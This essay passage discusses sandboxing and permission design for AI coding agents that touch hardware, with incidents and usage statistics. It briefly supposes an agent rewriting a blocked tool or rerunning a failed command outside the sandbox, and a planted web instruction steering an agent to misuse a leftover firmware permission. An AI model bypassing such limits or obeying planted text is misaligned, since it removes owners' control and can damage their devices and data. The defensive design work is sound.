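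A sandbox may not stop Claude from changing the brightness setting. The first command would probably fail, because that setting is outside the project folder. Claude may then offer to run the command again outside the sandbox, where it would have the person's full access. The person wants a dimmer screen and has just seen a harmless-looking command fail, so they may well agree.

Suppose the agent has no such shell, only a small brightness control that runs outside the sandbox under an ordinary user account. The control can report the current brightness and set it between 10% and 100%. It uses the operating system's documented function and accepts only a number in that range. The minimum keeps the screen readable. If the function fails, the agent has to tell the person, who can decide what to do next.

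| | Administrator shell | Brightness control |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can change | Almost anything on the computer | Screen brightness |
| Range | Whatever the device accepts | 10% to 100% |
| After a failure | The agent can try other methods | The agent reports the failure |
| What the person approves | A script | A brightness level |
| When access ends | When somebody closes the shell | When the task ends |
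| Likely worst result | A bricked laptop | The wrong brightness |

The agent must not be able to change the control's limits. Devin, a coding agent, had a tool that could make any network port on its computer public. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly suggest restricting the tool to a safe range of ports and allowing that range to be changed only from outside the agent's sandbox.

Ending a permission when the task ends matters much more for a tool that installs firmware than for one that sets screen brightness. With a leftover firmware permission, the agent could use the tool by mistake during a later task, or a web page with planted instructions could get the agent to use it. With a leftover brightness permission, the agent could only make the screen too dim or too bright.

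The shell already exists, but somebody has to write the brightness control, and then others for the keyboard light, the fan profile and every other setting people ask about. The brightness control also can't repair a laptop whose documented brightness function is broken. Operating systems already have documented functions for many common settings, so much of the work would be wrapping these safely. People may still be better off changing unusual settings by hand.

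### Rules for agents and hardware

An agent should have no direct access to hardware until a task requires it, and most programming tasks never do. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's default of no access, which is safer than a list of forbidden commands. Wang and Zheng point out that blocking a tool by name can't contain a hostile program, which can rename the tool or write its own version. An agent with no hostile intent could also write its own version while looking for another way to finish its task. A list of forbidden commands is still useful as an extra precaution.

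When a task does involve hardware, the agent often only needs to read from it. It can find out why a fan is loud, or how much a drive has written, without changing either device. But telling the agent only to read would not have been enough on Darcy's Surface, where, by his account, a program couldn't determine from outside whether a request would read or write. The driver or the tool has to separate reads from writes, and it should offer only readings that the manufacturer has identified as safe.

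Permission to use a device, such as a printer or camera, shouldn't include permission to reconfigure it. Before an agent changes a device's firmware, the user should see which device it will change, where the new firmware comes from and whether the change can be undone.

Agents also need limits on how much they write to disk and how much they compute. If an owner allows an agent a tenth of a drive's rated endurance over five years, and the drive is rated for 600 terabytes of writes, the agent can write 60 terabytes, or about 33 gigabytes a day. Rui Fan's machine was writing 1.76 terabytes a day, so it would have reached that daily limit in about 27 minutes. Large software projects can legitimately exceed 33 gigabytes on a busy day, so an agent that reaches the limit should pause and ask the owner to allow more. A computing limit could cap how much of the processor the agent uses and for how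 long, especially on an old laptop with poor cooling.

The limit on writes has to cover the agent program itself, because it wrote Codex's log. Anthropic recommends a container or virtual machine for people who want all of Claude Code inside one boundary, and warns that the command sandbox alone isn't sufficient for fully unattended work. Someone still has to limit the container's total writes. Sandlock lets an agent program restrict its own access to files and the network after it starts, but a separate program has to run the supervisor that enforces the memory and process limits.

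Firmware work should begin only after someone has tested a way to recover the device. Brown had a backup of his BIOS, but he discovered only after the board failed that his equipment couldn't recognise the chip. He would have found the problem while the computer still worked if he had tried reading the chip with that equipment first. For an ordinary owner, the recovery method might be the manufacturer's recovery mode and a USB stick containing the right file. If no method has been tested, the agent should not change the firmware unless the owner accepts that the device may become permanently unusable.

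### What the restrictions cost

Sandboxes block a lot of legitimate work. Docker doesn't run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most programs that use databases can't connect to them from there. Users can exempt a command, but it then runs with their full access. Anthropic suggests permitting a single folder or website instead where possible, which solves many problems while keeping the command in the sandbox.

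People who run into too many refusals may turn the protection off. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user says that Codex couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. The user turned on full access to avoid this and later found that about 240 gigabytes of files had disappeared. A looser sandbox that let Codex create files would have protected the user better than the strict one they turned off.

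Frequent approval prompts have a similar effect. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used bypass mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of terminal users have written a rule that pre-approves some commands, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Users would probably pay more attention to fewer prompts, but even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so even rare prompts would protect firmware poorly.

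Automatic review reduces the interruptions, and Anthropic says that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may be because the most active users turned it on first. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Firmware updates on computers that people depend on are also high-stakes changes.

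The rules most hinder people who develop hardware. Someone writing a driver or firmware may need to send untested commands to a device all day, and an agent that had to ask permission each time would be almost useless. For this work, it makes more sense to give the agent full control of one test device and keep it away from the rest of the computer. Charlie Miller used a test board in his battery research for a similar reason.

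A company can budget for spare boards, but a volunteer who writes Linux drivers for the only laptop they own can't easily afford them and may reasonably decide to accept the risk. That volunteer would be wise to test the recovery equipment first and stay at the keyboard while the agent works.
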